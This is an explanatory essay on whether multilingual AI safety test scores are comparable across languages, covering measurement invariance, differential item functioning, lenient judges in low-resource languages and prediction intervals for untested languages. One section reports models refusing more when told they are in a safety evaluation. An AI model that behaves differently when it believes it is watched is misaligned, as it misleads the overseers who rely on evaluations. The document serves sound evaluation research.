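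## Whether a safety score means the same thing in two languages

Testers compare and average failure rates across languages. This only makes sense if a 10 percent failure rate means the same thing in Swahili as in English. It may not, because in one of the languages the prompts may be harder to refuse, the judge may miss more harmful answers, or the model may be more cautious because it recognizes the test.

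### Measurement invariance

Researchers who survey people in many countries have the same problem. The European Social Survey asks people how much they resemble someone who wants equal treatment for everyone in the world. Suppose Swedes score higher on this question than Poles. They may care more about equality, or the Swedish wording may be easier to agree with. If the question has measurement invariance, the second explanation is ruled out. *Measurement Invariance* (Van De Schoot, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) gives the usual definition, which is that the relation between people's answers and the trait being measured must be the same in every group.

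Invariance comes in levels. Zercher, Schmidt and colleagues (2015), in *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*, define three of them with an equation for the answer to each question:

answer = intercept + loading × trait + noise

The loading is how strongly the answer responds to the trait, and the intercept is the expected answer when the trait is zero.

- Configural invariance means that the same questions measure the trait in every group. The loadings and intercepts may still differ, so researchers can't compare numbers between groups.
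- Metric invariance means that the loadings are also equal. A one-unit rise in the trait then changes the answers by the same amount everywhere, and researchers can compare how strongly the trait relates to other things.
- Scalar invariance means that the intercepts are equal too. Only then can researchers compare averages between groups.

In an invented example, one model has a true safety of 5 and another has a true safety of 10. Each model is equally safe in every language, but the test converts safety into a score differently in each language.

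| Language | Score | Model with safety 5 | Model with safety 10 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 30 + 6 × safety | 60 | 90 | 30 |
| Language A | 10 + 6 × safety | 40 | 70 | 30 |
| Language B | 30 + 3 × safety | 45 | 60 | 15 |

English and language A have metric invariance but not scalar invariance. The gap between the two models is the same in both languages, but both models look 20 points less safe in language A than they are. In language B, the gap is also wrong, so metric invariance fails too. Ranking models within one language requires no invariance across languages, but claiming that a model is less safe in Swahili than in English requires scalar invariance.

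Full scalar invariance is rare. Many researchers settle for partial invariance, which requires equal loadings and intercepts for at least two questions per trait. Others allow small differences between groups. Zercher and colleagues tried both an exact test and an approximate one on three survey questions about tolerance, equality and care for nature. They had 173,071 respondents in 90 groups, one for each of 15 European countries in each of six survey rounds. The exact test justified comparing averages for 37 of the groups and the approximate test for 73. Since even three carefully worded questions don't work the same way across Europe, nobody should assume that hundreds of translated safety prompts do so worldwide.

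### Differential item functioning and anchors

A test can fail to be invariant because of particular questions. A question shows differential item functioning (DIF) if people from two groups who are equal in the trait the test measures have different chances of giving a certain answer. In a multilingual safety test, the questions are prompts, the groups are languages, and models take the place of people. For example, a prompt shows DIF if a model that is equally safe in Bengali and English is less likely to refuse it in Bengali.

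DIF is difficult to tell apart from a real difference in safety. Suppose all models fail more often in Swahili. They could be less safe in Swahili by some fixed amount, or they could be just as safe while every Swahili prompt is harder by the same amount. Both explanations predict exactly the same answers, so no amount of data can distinguish them. *DIF Statistical Inference Without Knowing Anchoring Items* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) proves this for a standard statistical model of test answers.

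The usual solution is to use anchor items, which are questions that researchers assume to be equally hard in both groups. If models also do worse on the anchors in Swahili, the researchers conclude that the models are less safe there, and they can then look for other prompts that are unusually hard. But Strobl, Kopf and colleagues (2021), in *Anchor Point Selection*, point out that researchers working with real data can't check whether they chose the right anchors. Some methods assume that most questions are free of differential item functioning (DIF), and others that the questions favouring one group balance those favouring the other. Either assumption is plausible for a school exam that experts have refined for years, but less plausible for translated prompts, because a weak translation system or missing vocabulary could make many of them harder in the same language.

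The reason a model gives more harmful answers in Swahili matters for extrapolation, even if it may not matter to users. A mistranslated prompt affects the score on one test, while a lack of safety training in Swahili will also affect answers to other prompts, and perhaps answers in other languages that lack such training.

### A statistical model of safety answers

Zhang and colleagues tried to separate these causes with a method from educational testing called item response theory, which estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions at the same time. Their equation gives the probability that a model answers a prompt safely:

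P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

| Symbol | Meaning | Differs by |
|---|---|---|
| θ | the model's general safety | model |
| δ | how much safer (or, if negative, less safe) the model is in this language than in English | model and language |
| β | how hard the prompt is to refuse in English | prompt |
| γ | how much harder prompts in this language are in general | language |
| τ | how much harder this particular prompt is in this language, beyond γ (its DIF) | prompt and language |
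| α | how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones | prompt |

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. For English, the researchers set δ, γ and τ to zero, so the equation describes every other language relative to English.

Suppose α = 1, θ = 1, β = −1 and everything else is zero. Then P(safe) = σ(2), or 0.88. If a bad translation makes the prompt two units harder (τ = 2), the probability drops to σ(0), or 0.50. The failure rate on this prompt rises from 12 to 50 percent even though the model is no less safe. With α = 2, the probability would drop from 0.98 to 0.50, because a higher α makes it more sensitive to the difference between the model's safety and the prompt's difficulty.

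Setting δ to −2 or γ to 2 would also have given 0.50, so the researchers can't identify the cause from a single answer. They have to look at patterns across many answers. A large τ affects one prompt in all models, and a low δ affects one model on all prompts. But even with many answers, lowering δ by the same amount for every model gives the same probabilities as raising γ by that amount. The researchers therefore have to rely on assumptions to decide whether all models are less safe in Javanese or the language is harder for all of them.

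### The data and the anchors

Zhang and colleagues tested 16 models on MultiJail's 315 prompts in all ten of its languages. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, and most were small or cheap versions. Each model ran with up to four sampling settings, for 61 configurations in total. Each configuration answered each prompt ten times in each language, giving about 1.9 million answers. GPT-5.2 graded the answers from 1 (full compliance) to 5 (clear refusal), and the researchers counted 4 and 5 as safe.

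They first checked whether the prompts measure a single trait, which is close to testing configural invariance. On MultiJail, the main factor behind the answers was 7.4 times as strong as the next one, well above their cut-off of 3. On XSafety, which they used to check their results, the ratio was only 3.3. They report this analysis for the pooled data, not for each language, so the trait could still have a different structure in some languages.

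Choosing anchors was harder. A standard method that repeatedly discards prompts with DIF ended up with no prompts at all, because every candidate behaved differently in at least one language. The researchers then used a looser rule:

1. Keep only prompts with between 5 and 95 percent safe answers, since prompts that nearly all or nearly no models refuse provide little information.
2. For each of these, measure how differently it behaves in English and in each of the other nine languages, and average the results.
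3. Use the 40 prompts with the smallest average difference as anchors, and assume that their τ is close to zero but not exactly zero.

They also assumed that most other values of τ are small and a few are large.

To test the rule, they simulated data in which they knew which prompts had DIF. When half of the prompts had DIF, some harder and some easier than in English, 27 percent of the anchors the rule chose had DIF, compared with the 50 percent expected from random picks. But when all the prompts with DIF were harder, 60 percent of the chosen anchors had DIF, which is worse than chance. The researchers based the mixture of harder and easier prompts in the first simulation on their own estimates, which already depended on their anchors. They acknowledge that the first simulation is therefore a consistency check and not independent proof. The rule is least reliable where translation makes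 most prompts harder, which could easily happen in a language with little text.

### The models that failed most often in English

Twenty-two configurations failed more often in English than in any other tested language. Of these, 16 were Grok, four were DeepSeek and two were Claude. The four DeepSeek configurations are the same model with different settings, so counting models is fairer. With one configuration per model, English was the weakest language for 6 of 16 models.

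The gap was large for Grok, whose failure rate averaged 22.0 percent in English and 12.3 percent in Bengali, its safest language. Most of the difference came from the versions that don't reason before answering, which failed 35.4 percent of the time in English and 18.8 percent in Bengali. The reasoning versions failed 10.0 percent of the time in English and 6.8 percent in Bengali.

Grok may have looked safer in Bengali only because it didn't understand the prompts. To check, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini to look for answers that showed the model hadn't understood the language, then recalculated the failure rates without them. They also left out answers that the company's interface had blocked.

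| Language | Failure rate (%) | Answers showing incomprehension (%) | Corrected failure rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.0 | 0.6 | 22.3 |
| Javanese | 15.4 | 4.0 | 16.1 |
| Swahili | 14.7 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| Bengali | 12.3 | 0.7 | 12.5 |

The correction barely changed anything. But the audit counted an answer as incomprehension only if the model said that it couldn't read the language, asked for a translation, replied in an unrelated language or went completely off topic. If Grok recognized one alarming word and refused without understanding the rest, the audit counted that as a genuine refusal. Akinode and colleagues separately labeled answers that missed the point of the prompt, and found far more of them in African languages.

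Another possible explanation is that the prompts, which were written in English, became less effective when translated. Zhang and colleagues reply that all the models got the same prompts, so weaker translations can't explain why Grok did worse in English while the GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese. They also repeated the analysis using each of the other nine languages as the reference instead of English, and between 19 and 22 configurations still failed most often in English.

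On XSafety, 22 configurations again failed most often in English, this time out of 53, but eight of the Grok configurations no longer did and eight GPT configurations now did. XSafety has different prompts and six different languages, and the researchers collected only one answer per prompt. So which models do worst in English seems to depend partly on the test.

### Why some prompts are harder in translation

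Zhang and colleagues scored the translations with four automatic measures and found that translation quality explained only about 1 percent of the variation in τ. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali also rated 945 translated prompts, and their ratings explained even less.

A few mistranslations still had large effects. The researchers found six severe mistranslations among the prompts with the most extreme τ, where they expected about two badly translated prompts by chance. A request to hot-wire a car became, in Bengali, a request to heat one. Its estimated τ was 8.2, and only 43 percent of the answers counted as safe. A question about drugging someone's drink became one about drinking it. Translation errors matter little for the average over hundreds of prompts but can ruin the result for a single prompt.

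Zhang and colleagues report that the prompts with the highest τ tend to involve physical crimes such as theft, but much of theft's high average comes from the same car prompt. In their list of the 100 highest values, theft has the highest average, 4.02, from 18 pairs of prompt and language. At least eight of those pairs are the hot-wiring prompt in different languages. Without these eight, theft still has many entries on the list, but its average falls to about 2.1, slightly below discrimination at 2.17.

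Cultural differences may explain some of the rest. Native speakers looked at 30 prompts with perfect translations and extreme τ, and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12 of them. Some prompts mentioned the FBI or American social security numbers, which mean less to a reader in Bangladesh. The sample is small, and the researchers call cultural mismatch only a plausible contributor.

Vij and colleagues describe a similar case from the government institutes' joint test. Canada's institute prepared the Cantonese prompts for readers in Hong Kong but graded the answers by Canadian law. One prompt was supposed to test whether the model would help violate the copyright on T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. That copyright has expired in Canada, so the request was legal there and a refusal would have been over-refusal. Even with a flawless translation, the prompt would not have tested whether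 the model helps violate copyright.

### Predicting a language left out of the data

Zhang and colleagues also used their equation to extrapolate. For each of the ten languages in turn, they estimated the equation from answers in the other nine and predicted which answers in the left-out language would be safe. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen safe answer a higher predicted probability of being safe than a randomly chosen unsafe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

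Their method scored 0.875 on average, and between 0.765 and 0.910 for individual languages. Using only each model's average failure rate in the other languages scored 0.701. Methods based on the failure rate in the missing language scored 0.5 because they had no data. Leaving τ out of the equation did not change the 0.875 average, since nobody can estimate how a prompt behaves in a language without answers in that language.

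The comparison with 0.701 may overstate how good the method is. The researchers didn't compare it with simply using each prompt's average failure rate in the other nine languages, which might do nearly as well. When they left out a family of models instead of a language, looking up each prompt's failure rate in each language scored 0.863, slightly better than their method's 0.834. Knowing which prompts are hard seems to account for much of the method's success.

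A high AUC also doesn't mean the predicted failure rate is right, since AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. Suppose a method predicts failure rates of 2, 4, 6 and 8 percent for four prompts, and the true rates are 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent. The order is perfect, but the predicted average is 5 percent and the true average is 50 percent.

Zhang and colleagues compared predicted and observed probabilities for answers they had left out at random, and the two matched well. For left-out languages, they report only AUC. The failure rate in a new language depends on that language's γ and each model's δ, which the other nine languages don't determine. The test is therefore good evidence that the same prompts and models tend to produce failures in a new language, which can help testers decide what to try first. It provides no evidence about the failure rate in that language, which a safety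 claim needs.

### Judges that are more lenient in some languages

Even with perfectly matched prompts, the judge can make the scores incomparable. Suppose a model's true failure rate is 20 percent in two languages. In both, the judge wrongly flags 2 percent of the safe answers. It catches 95 percent of the harmful answers in one language but only 70 percent in the other. The reported failure rates are then:

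- 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.02, or 20.6 percent
- 0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.02, or 15.6 percent

The language in which the judge is worse looks 5 points safer.

In the joint test by Vij and colleagues, the judge disagreed with human annotators on more than 5 percent of the answers in six of the ten languages. Japanese and Telugu had the highest rates, followed by Mandarin (10.6 percent), Farsi (8.9), French (8.3) and Korean (6.7). In every non-English language where the institutes tested jailbreaks, jailbreaks caused the most disagreements. A disagreement rate doesn't show whether a judge is too strict or too lenient, but this judge's most common error was passing harmful answers that opened with a warning. If the institutes had relied only on its labels, they would probably have reported too few failures.

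Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) found in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* that automatic judges tend to be more lenient in languages with less text available. They gave eight judges the same questions and answers in 23 languages, using professional human translations. Four were language models instructed to rate answers from 1 to 5. The other four were reward models, which developers train to score answers and then use to train language models. Nearly all the judges gave their highest scores to answers in Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic and their lowest to answers in English, Italian, French and Spanish. The language models' instructions were in the language of the answer, so differences in wording could have affected their scores. But the reward models had no such instructions, and the link between little text and high scores was even stronger for them.

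The effect can be large when testers apply the same cut-off in every language. On safety questions, one reward model accepted 23 percent of the answers in English and 67 percent in Ukrainian. It still passed the standard check for reward models in both languages, choosing the better of two answers 93 percent of the time in English and 87 percent in Ukrainian. A judge can therefore rank answers well within each language and still be far too lenient in one of them, which matches the difference between metric and scalar invariance.

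Zhou and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 mini as a judge of safety questions. With the same cut-off for every language, its acceptance rates differed by up to 19.6 points between languages. It was rating answers on a general quality scale, and a judge that only labels answers as safe or unsafe may be more consistent. But if a safety judge has the same bias, measured failure rates in languages with little text will be too low.

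Such a bias could also produce the pattern Zhang and colleagues found for Grok, since a judge that is strictest in English will report the most failures there. But when they read 300 pairs of prompts and answers from the configurations that did worst in English, they found detailed help in English and short refusals in the other languages. Judge bias is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though it may have widened the gap.

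The study checked its judge, GPT-5.2, only lightly in each language. Two people graded 30 answers per language, mostly using Google Translate. Their agreement with the judge, corrected for chance, was perfect (1) in Arabic, Korean and Swahili and about 0.73 in Bengali and Chinese. Thirty answers are too few to tell whether those differences are real. Switching the judge to Claude Sonnet 4.5 also raised the measured failure rate of one GPT-4o mini configuration from 6.6 to 9.7 percent.

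Many researchers check their judges even less. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, covers some studies that never compared the judge with people, and an older evaluation in which GPT-4 agreed with people especially rarely in Bengali, Marathi, Punjabi and Odia. Testers could correct for a judge's errors by having fluent speakers grade a sample of answers in each language. Untested languages have no such sample, and testers may not find anyone to grade one in a language with few speakers.

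### Models that notice the test

A model may also behave differently during a test than in ordinary use, and the size of the difference may depend on the language. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (Garg, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models on 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada. Each request came after a short note in the same language. One version of the note told the model only that it was a helpful assistant. Another added that the conversation was a formal safety evaluation.

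| Change in refusals when told of a safety test (percentage points) | English | Indic languages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | +10.6 | +14.4 |
| Harmless requests | +1.1 | +4.5 |

When given the note about a safety test, the models refused harmful requests about as often in the Indic languages as in English. Since the note had a larger effect in the Indic languages, the models must have refused about 4 percentage points less often there without it. A test that a model recognizes could therefore hide a real difference between languages. It would also exaggerate over-refusal, mainly in the Indic languages.

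The models refused harmful requests 4.6 points more often when the note said a safety team would review the conversation than when it said the company logged conversations to improve its service.

The pattern didn't hold for every model. Gemma 3 reacted less in every Indic language than in English, partly because it already refused over 90 percent of the harmful requests in Telugu and Kannada. The judge's labels were also less reliable in Telugu than in the other languages. More importantly, Garg and colleagues told the models about the test, whereas models usually have to infer this from a benchmark's prompts. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether models recognize a test as easily in Tamil as in English. Unnatural wording could make tests easier to recognize in poorly translated languages, which would inflate the scores there. If models instead recognize tests mainly in English,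 the English scores would be inflated.

### Invariance in an untested language

The broadest evidence on whether translated questions keep their properties comes from tests of ability. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) analysed the answers of about 100 open models to school mathematics problems in eleven languages and general knowledge questions in seven. They used the quarter of the questions with the most stable difficulty as anchors and tested the rest for differential item functioning (DIF) relative to English. A question shows DIF if models of equal ability have different chances of answering it correctly in the two languages. On average, 48.3 percent of the tested mathematics problems and 31.8 percent of the tested knowledge questions did.

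The figures were highest in Swahili, at 63 percent for mathematics and 69 percent for general knowledge, and Telugu also reached 63 percent in mathematics. Even if none of the anchors had DIF, about half of all the questions did in these cases. Many methods of choosing anchors rely on the assumption that most questions are free of DIF, which is therefore weakest in the languages furthest from English.

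Dhar and colleagues also compared how well two properties of a question carry over between languages, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (the same order in every language). For the mathematics problems, difficulty scored 0.53 and discrimination, the α in the equation above, only 0.19. Zhang and colleagues assume metric invariance by giving each prompt a single α for all languages. Their own checks also give some reason to doubt this assumption, because even their anchors showed signs of a different α in an average of three of the nine other languages.

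Results for safety prompts may differ from those for mathematics problems, and Dhar and colleagues tested only models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. Still, mathematics should be among the easiest subjects to translate, since the numbers stay the same. Requests full of slang, euphemisms and references to local crimes are unlikely to translate better.

For tested languages, researchers can look for DIF, reject bad translations and compare the judge with native speakers. For an untested language they have no answers to compare, so they cannot know whether the anchors still work there. They have reason to doubt it, since Zhang and colleagues found no prompt that passed the strict test in just ten languages, and adding languages can only make the test harder to pass. A prediction for an untested language must therefore assume that the prompts and the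 judge would work as they do in the tested languages, in addition to any assumption about how safe the model is. Researchers might use the differences in failure rates among tested languages to estimate how far a new language could deviate, but those differences also include differences in the prompts and the judge. They could check a particular language by translating the prompts, running them and having fluent speakers grade the answers, but that would mean testing the language rather than predicting its results.

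## What a sample says statistically about the remaining languages

The variation in failure rates among the tested languages gives some idea of how far an untested language's rate might be from the average. But the margin of error in a test report often leaves out this variation. It accounts for the chance that other prompts would have given a different result, and is calculated as if the tested languages were the only ones.

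### The fixed-effect fallacy

The psychologist Herbert Clark described this mistake in 1973, in experiments that used small sets of words. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells a thought experiment he used. Suppose that people type nouns and verbs equally fast on average. One experimenter draws a few of each, and her nouns happen to be easier to type. She tests many people. They type the nouns faster, and the difference is statistically significant. A second experimenter draws different words and finds the opposite, also with a significant difference. Both could repeat their experiments with new people and the same words and get the same results. But neither has learned anything about nouns and verbs in general, because the results depend on the words and neither experimenter varied them.

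An effect is fixed if it is the same throughout the population a claim covers, and random if it varies. The experimenters treated the effect of their word choice as fixed when it was random, a mistake called the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments of this kind in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. In extreme cases, standard tests found nonexistent effects at least ten times as often as they should have. A test with an intended false-alarm rate of 5 percent would then have an actual rate of at least 50 percent.

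The same mistake is easy to make with language models. Ball and colleagues asked GPT-4 to count the word "mango" in 500 random lists of 20 words, each of them "mango" or "peach". GPT-4 got 48.2 percent right, with the usual margin of error of about 4 points for 500 lists. When they put the list before the question instead of after it, GPT-4 got 76.2 percent right. When they kept the original wording but used the words "airedale" and "aspidistra", it got 29.6 percent. The 4-point margin was adequate for predicting results on more mango and peach lists with the same wording, but far too small for a claim about GPT-4's ability to count in general.

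In a multilingual safety test, languages play the role that words play in Clark's fallacy. Neuwinger and colleagues give a 95 percent interval of 12.2 to 15.2 percent for Olmo's average failure rate on translated prompts. They calculated it by repeatedly resampling their 200 original prompts while keeping the languages the same. The interval is sound for the average over those languages, but reading it as a range for other languages commits Clark's fallacy, because the rate varies widely between languages. Olmo's was 2.4 percent in French and 25.8 percent in Albanian.

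### Variation between and within languages

Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025), in *From tests to effect sizes*, split the variation in test scores into parts. They treat the score from one run of a test in one language as a sum:

score = the model's overall average + deviation of the language + deviation of the run

If the two deviations are independent, their variances (the squares of their spreads) add up:

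total variance = variance between languages + variance within a language

The variance within a language has two sources. The model may answer differently when testers run it again, and the score depends on which questions happen to be in the test.

To measure these parts, the researchers gave four small open models a question-answering test in 12 languages and collected five answers to each question. Scores run from 0 to 100, and the table gives standard deviations in points.

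| Model | Between languages | Within a language (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.1 | 1.2 |
| Clarus 7B | 8.9 | 0.9 |
| TowerInstruct 7B | 11.0 | 0.7 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 12.0 | 1.5 |

For each model, the language made far more difference than the choice of questions or the randomness of the answers. More questions per language therefore barely improve an estimate of the model's average over all languages. The standard error of that estimate is

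standard error = √( (between² + within²) ÷ number of languages )

For Aya Expanse, this gives √((12.0² + 1.5²) / 12), or 3.49 points. It would fall to 3.46 with unlimited questions and answers in the same 12 languages, and to 2.47 with 24 languages and the same number of questions in each.

Comparisons between models can also look more certain than they are if the choice of datasets is treated as fixed. Sälevä and colleagues reanalysed a test of finding names in text, with 61 datasets in 51 languages. One version of the model Glot500 beat one version of the older mBERT by 12.2 points on average. With the datasets fixed, that lead was 41.7 times its standard error. When the researchers drew ten datasets at random each time, the ratio dropped to 3.6. Using ten datasets instead of 61 would alone have lowered it only to about 17, so most of the drop came from letting the choice of datasets vary.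 The lead is still convincing at 3.6 standard errors, but several smaller leads were no longer significant.

These tests measure ability in small models, and the balance between adding languages and adding prompts can be different for safety. Qwen3.5-27B failed on at most 1.2 percent of the translated prompts in each of the 59 non-English languages that Neuwinger and colleagues tested. When rates vary so little between languages, noise from the prompts matters more. The models that most need testing are the ones whose rates do vary, and for them adding languages usually helps more than adding prompts.

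### The average and the next language

Medical researchers have a similar problem when they combine trials from different hospitals. A confidence interval gives a range for the average effect, while a prediction interval gives a range for the effect in one new setting. *Plea for routinely presenting prediction intervals in meta-analysis* (IntHout, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2016) compares the two using seven trials of steroids for nasal polyps. On average, steroids improved symptoms by 0.51 on a standardized scale, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.96. The prediction interval ran from an improvement of 1.60 to a worsening of 0.58. Steroids helped on average, but the estimated chance that they would do nothing or cause harm in a new setting was 14.7 percent.

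One study covered 479 meta-analyses in which the average effect was statistically significant and the trials differed by more than chance would explain. In 72.4 percent of them, the prediction interval included an effect of zero.

The same method works for failure rates, but percentages are awkward because they can't go below 0 or above 100. Statisticians usually convert a failure rate p to log-odds:

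log-odds = ln( p ÷ (1 − p) )

A log-odds of −4 is a failure rate of 1.8 percent, −3 is 4.7 percent and −2 is 11.9 percent. Any interval on this scale converts back to percentages between 0 and 100.

Suppose a developer tests ten randomly chosen languages, and their log-odds have a mean of −3 and a spread of 1. The two 95 percent intervals are:

- For the average, −3 ± 2.26 × 1 × √(1/10), which is −3.72 to −2.28, or 2.4 to 9.2 percent.
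- For one new language, −3 ± 2.26 × 1 × √(1 + 1/10), which is −5.37 to −0.63, or 0.5 to 35 percent.

The factor 2.26 comes from the t-distribution. It is larger than the familiar 1.96 because ten languages give only a rough estimate of the spread. The extra 1 under the second root represents the new language's deviation from the average, which testing other languages does not reduce. The next table shows the effect of testing more languages if the mean and spread stay the same.

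| Languages tested | Interval for the average (%) | Interval for one new language (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 to 9.2 | 0.5 to 35 |
| 40 | 3.5 to 6.4 | 0.6 to 28 |
| Unlimited | 4.7 | 0.7 to 26 |

Even a developer who knew the average exactly could not rule out a failure rate of 26 percent in the next language. Testing more prompts per language would narrow the interval only slightly. With 500 prompts per language, noise adds a spread of only about 0.2 on the log-odds scale. Because variances add, removing all of that noise would reduce the total spread from 1 to 0.98 and the upper end of the first interval for a new language from 35 to 34 percent.

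An average on the log-odds scale describes a typical language, which in this example has a failure rate of 4.7 percent. If the log-odds follow a bell curve, the plain average of the failure rates is higher, about 7 percent, because a few languages with high failure rates pull it up. A developer who announces "4.7 percent on average" would therefore be understating the average in its usual sense.

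Differences in the prompts and the judge also affect the measured spread, so the intervals predict the result of the same test in a new language, not how safe the model is there.

### Bounds without a bell curve

The 35 percent upper end depends on the assumption that log-odds follow a bell curve, and ten languages are too few to check it. If a model does well in most languages and very badly in a few, a bell curve is the wrong shape. Two simpler results hold whatever the shape of the distribution.

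Suppose a developer draws n languages at random from a long list, and none of them fails. "Failing" can mean anything the developer fixes in advance, such as a failure rate above 10 percent. If a share p of all the languages fail, the chance of drawing none of them is (1 − p)^n. This chance is 5 percent when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true share of failing languages were larger than p, more than 95 percent of such draws would include at least one failing language. The developer can therefore be 95 percent confident that the share is at most p.

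The other result assumes only exchangeability, which means that swapping an untested language with a tested one would not change what we expect. Among the n tested languages and one new one, each is then equally likely to have the highest failure rate, so the probability that the new language fails more often than every tested one is 1/(n + 1), or lower if ties are possible.

| Languages tested | Upper bound on the share of failing languages if none failed | Chance that one new language is worse than all the tested ones |
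|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 9.1% |
| 20 | 14% | 4.8% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 1.7% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 0.3% |

These bounds are valid but weak. After ten clean results from a list of 200 languages, as many as 50 of the 200 could still fail. The rank result doesn't show how much worse a new language could be, and it covers only one new language at a time. With 190 untested languages, the chance that at least one is worse than all ten tested ones is 95 percent.

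The rank result is the simplest case of conformal prediction, a group of methods that derive prediction ranges from exchangeability. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) extends these methods to grouped data, such as answers grouped by language. The languages themselves have to be exchangeable, because an answer in a new language is not exchangeable with the answers in any one tested language or with all the answers pooled together. A test with 500 prompts in each of ten languages therefore provides ten cases, not 5,000, for predicting a new language.

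*Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) covers new groups that already have a few observations. For example, a tester might have 20 answers from a quick trial in Yoruba and want to predict a range for the next one. As with the rank result, the guarantee is an average over groups, so a method can be right for 95 percent of languages and still be wrong for Yoruba every time.

### When the assumptions fail

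Choosing test languages at random makes the tested and untested languages exchangeable, because any language on the list could have been chosen. Hand-picked languages are usually not exchangeable with the rest, since testers and developers favour the same well-resourced languages. Neither a larger sample nor a more sophisticated formula corrects this. IntHout and colleagues warn that prediction intervals are also valid only for settings similar to those already studied.

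Stratified sampling helps only if every stratum gets some tests. Suppose a developer tests none of the 100 low-resource languages on a list of 200, and the other 100 have an average failure rate of 3 percent. The average over the whole list could then be anywhere from 1.5 percent (if the untested half never fails) to 51.5 percent (if it always does). The data do not exclude either extreme, though nobody expects them. Any narrower range depends on an assumption about how the low-resource tier relates to the others, and the developer should state that assumption.

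Languages also resemble their relatives. If a model is safe in Spanish, it is probably safe in Portuguese too, so testing both provides less information than two unrelated languages would. This is known as Galton's problem, after the Victorian statistician Francis Galton, who objected that societies with the same custom may have copied or inherited it and so don't count as separate cases. If a test covers n languages in families of m languages each, and r is the correlation between two members of a family, the effective number of independent languages is

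effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

With 20 languages in five families of four and a correlation of 0.5 within families, the effective number of languages is 20 / (1 + 3 × 0.5), or 8. The standard error is about 1.6 times as large as it would be if the 20 languages were independent. Adding more languages from the same five families has little effect, because the effective number can never exceed 5 / 0.5, or 10. Eleven languages from unrelated families would give a more precise estimate than hundreds from those five.

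Languages can also behave alike because they share a script or received similar treatment in the developer's safety training, and these factors could matter more than family. The correlation of 0.5 is a made-up figure. The correction is unnecessary if testers draw languages at random from a full list and want only the average for that list, because random selection makes the ordinary standard error correct even if many of the languages are related. The correction matters when testers choose languages by hand, or pick a few families first and then several languages from each.

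### Ten well-resourced languages against 49 others

Neuwinger and colleagues publish a failure rate for each of their 59 languages, so anyone can hide most of the languages, predict their rates from the rest and check the prediction. Apertus v1.5 8B, a small open model from Switzerland, makes a good test case because it looks very safe in the languages that testers usually choose. On translated prompts, its failure rate was:

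- 0.1 percent in Chinese and German
- 0.4 percent in Korean and Russian
- 0.6 percent in Spanish, 0.7 in French and 0.8 in Arabic
- 0.9 percent in Italian and Japanese
- 1.2 percent in Portuguese

On the log-odds scale, these ten rates have a mean of −5.35 and a spread of 0.89, which gives a prediction interval of 0.06 to 3.75 percent for a new language. None of the other 49 languages is below this range, but seven are above it: Yoruba (15.5 percent), Hausa (11.1), Zulu (9.0), Swahili (8.4), Welsh (6.8), Irish (5.0) and Basque (4.3). If the interval worked as intended, only one or two of the 49 should lie above it. The ten languages also underestimate the average, giving 0.6 percent compared with 2.7 percent in the other 49.

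The count of seven is sensitive to rounding. The published rates have one decimal, so 0.1 percent could be anything from 0.05 to 0.15, a big difference in log-odds. If the Chinese and German rates were both 0.15 percent, the upper end of the interval would drop to 2.9 percent and 13 languages would be above it. If they were both 0.05 percent, it would rise to 6.1 percent and five languages would be above it. Yoruba, Hausa, Zulu, Swahili and Welsh are outside the interval in both cases and at the published rates.

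Comparing ranks avoids this problem. Portuguese does worst of the ten languages. If the other 49 were exchangeable with these ten, about one in eleven of them should do worse than the worst of the ten, but 32 do. If the ten had been drawn at random from all 59 languages, a result at least this lopsided would occur about once in 7,400 draws. The problem therefore lies more in the choice of languages than in the assumption of a bell curve.

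The results on harmless prompts suggest that Apertus really refuses less in the weak languages. It refused 41.0 percent of the harmless requests in Chinese and 36.0 percent in German, but 3.1 percent in Yoruba, 0.6 percent in Zulu and none in Hausa. A judge that was too strict with harmful answers in the weak languages would not explain this difference.

Olmo's rates in the same ten languages range from 2.4 percent in French to 15.4 percent in Korean, so its prediction interval is much wider, from 1 to 24 percent. At most four of the other 49 languages have rates above the interval, which is close to what a 95 percent interval should achieve. The ten languages are still not representative, since at least 21 of the 49 do worse than Korean, but the interval is wide enough to cover most of those languages. A range that extends to 24 percent also does not suggest that the model is safe in every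 language. False reassurance is more likely with a model like Apertus, whose uniformly good results in major languages produce a narrow interval.

### Partial pooling and leaving out a stratum

Testers who have some data from weak languages can make better use of it. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes the options for results that come in groups. With no pooling, each group gets its own separate estimate, which is noisy if the group is small. With complete pooling, all groups share one estimate, which hides their differences. Partial pooling is a compromise:

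estimate for a language = w × its own rate + (1 − w) × the average rate

w = variance between languages ÷ (variance between languages + noise variance in this language)

Suppose the average failure rate is 6 percent and the spread between languages is 5 points. If a model fails on 20 percent of 25 prompts in one language, the noise in that result is about 8 points. The weight on the language's own result, w, is then 25 / (25 + 64), or 0.28, and the estimate is 9.9 percent. With 400 prompts and the same failure rate, the noise falls to 2 points, w rises to 0.86 and the estimate is 18.1 percent.

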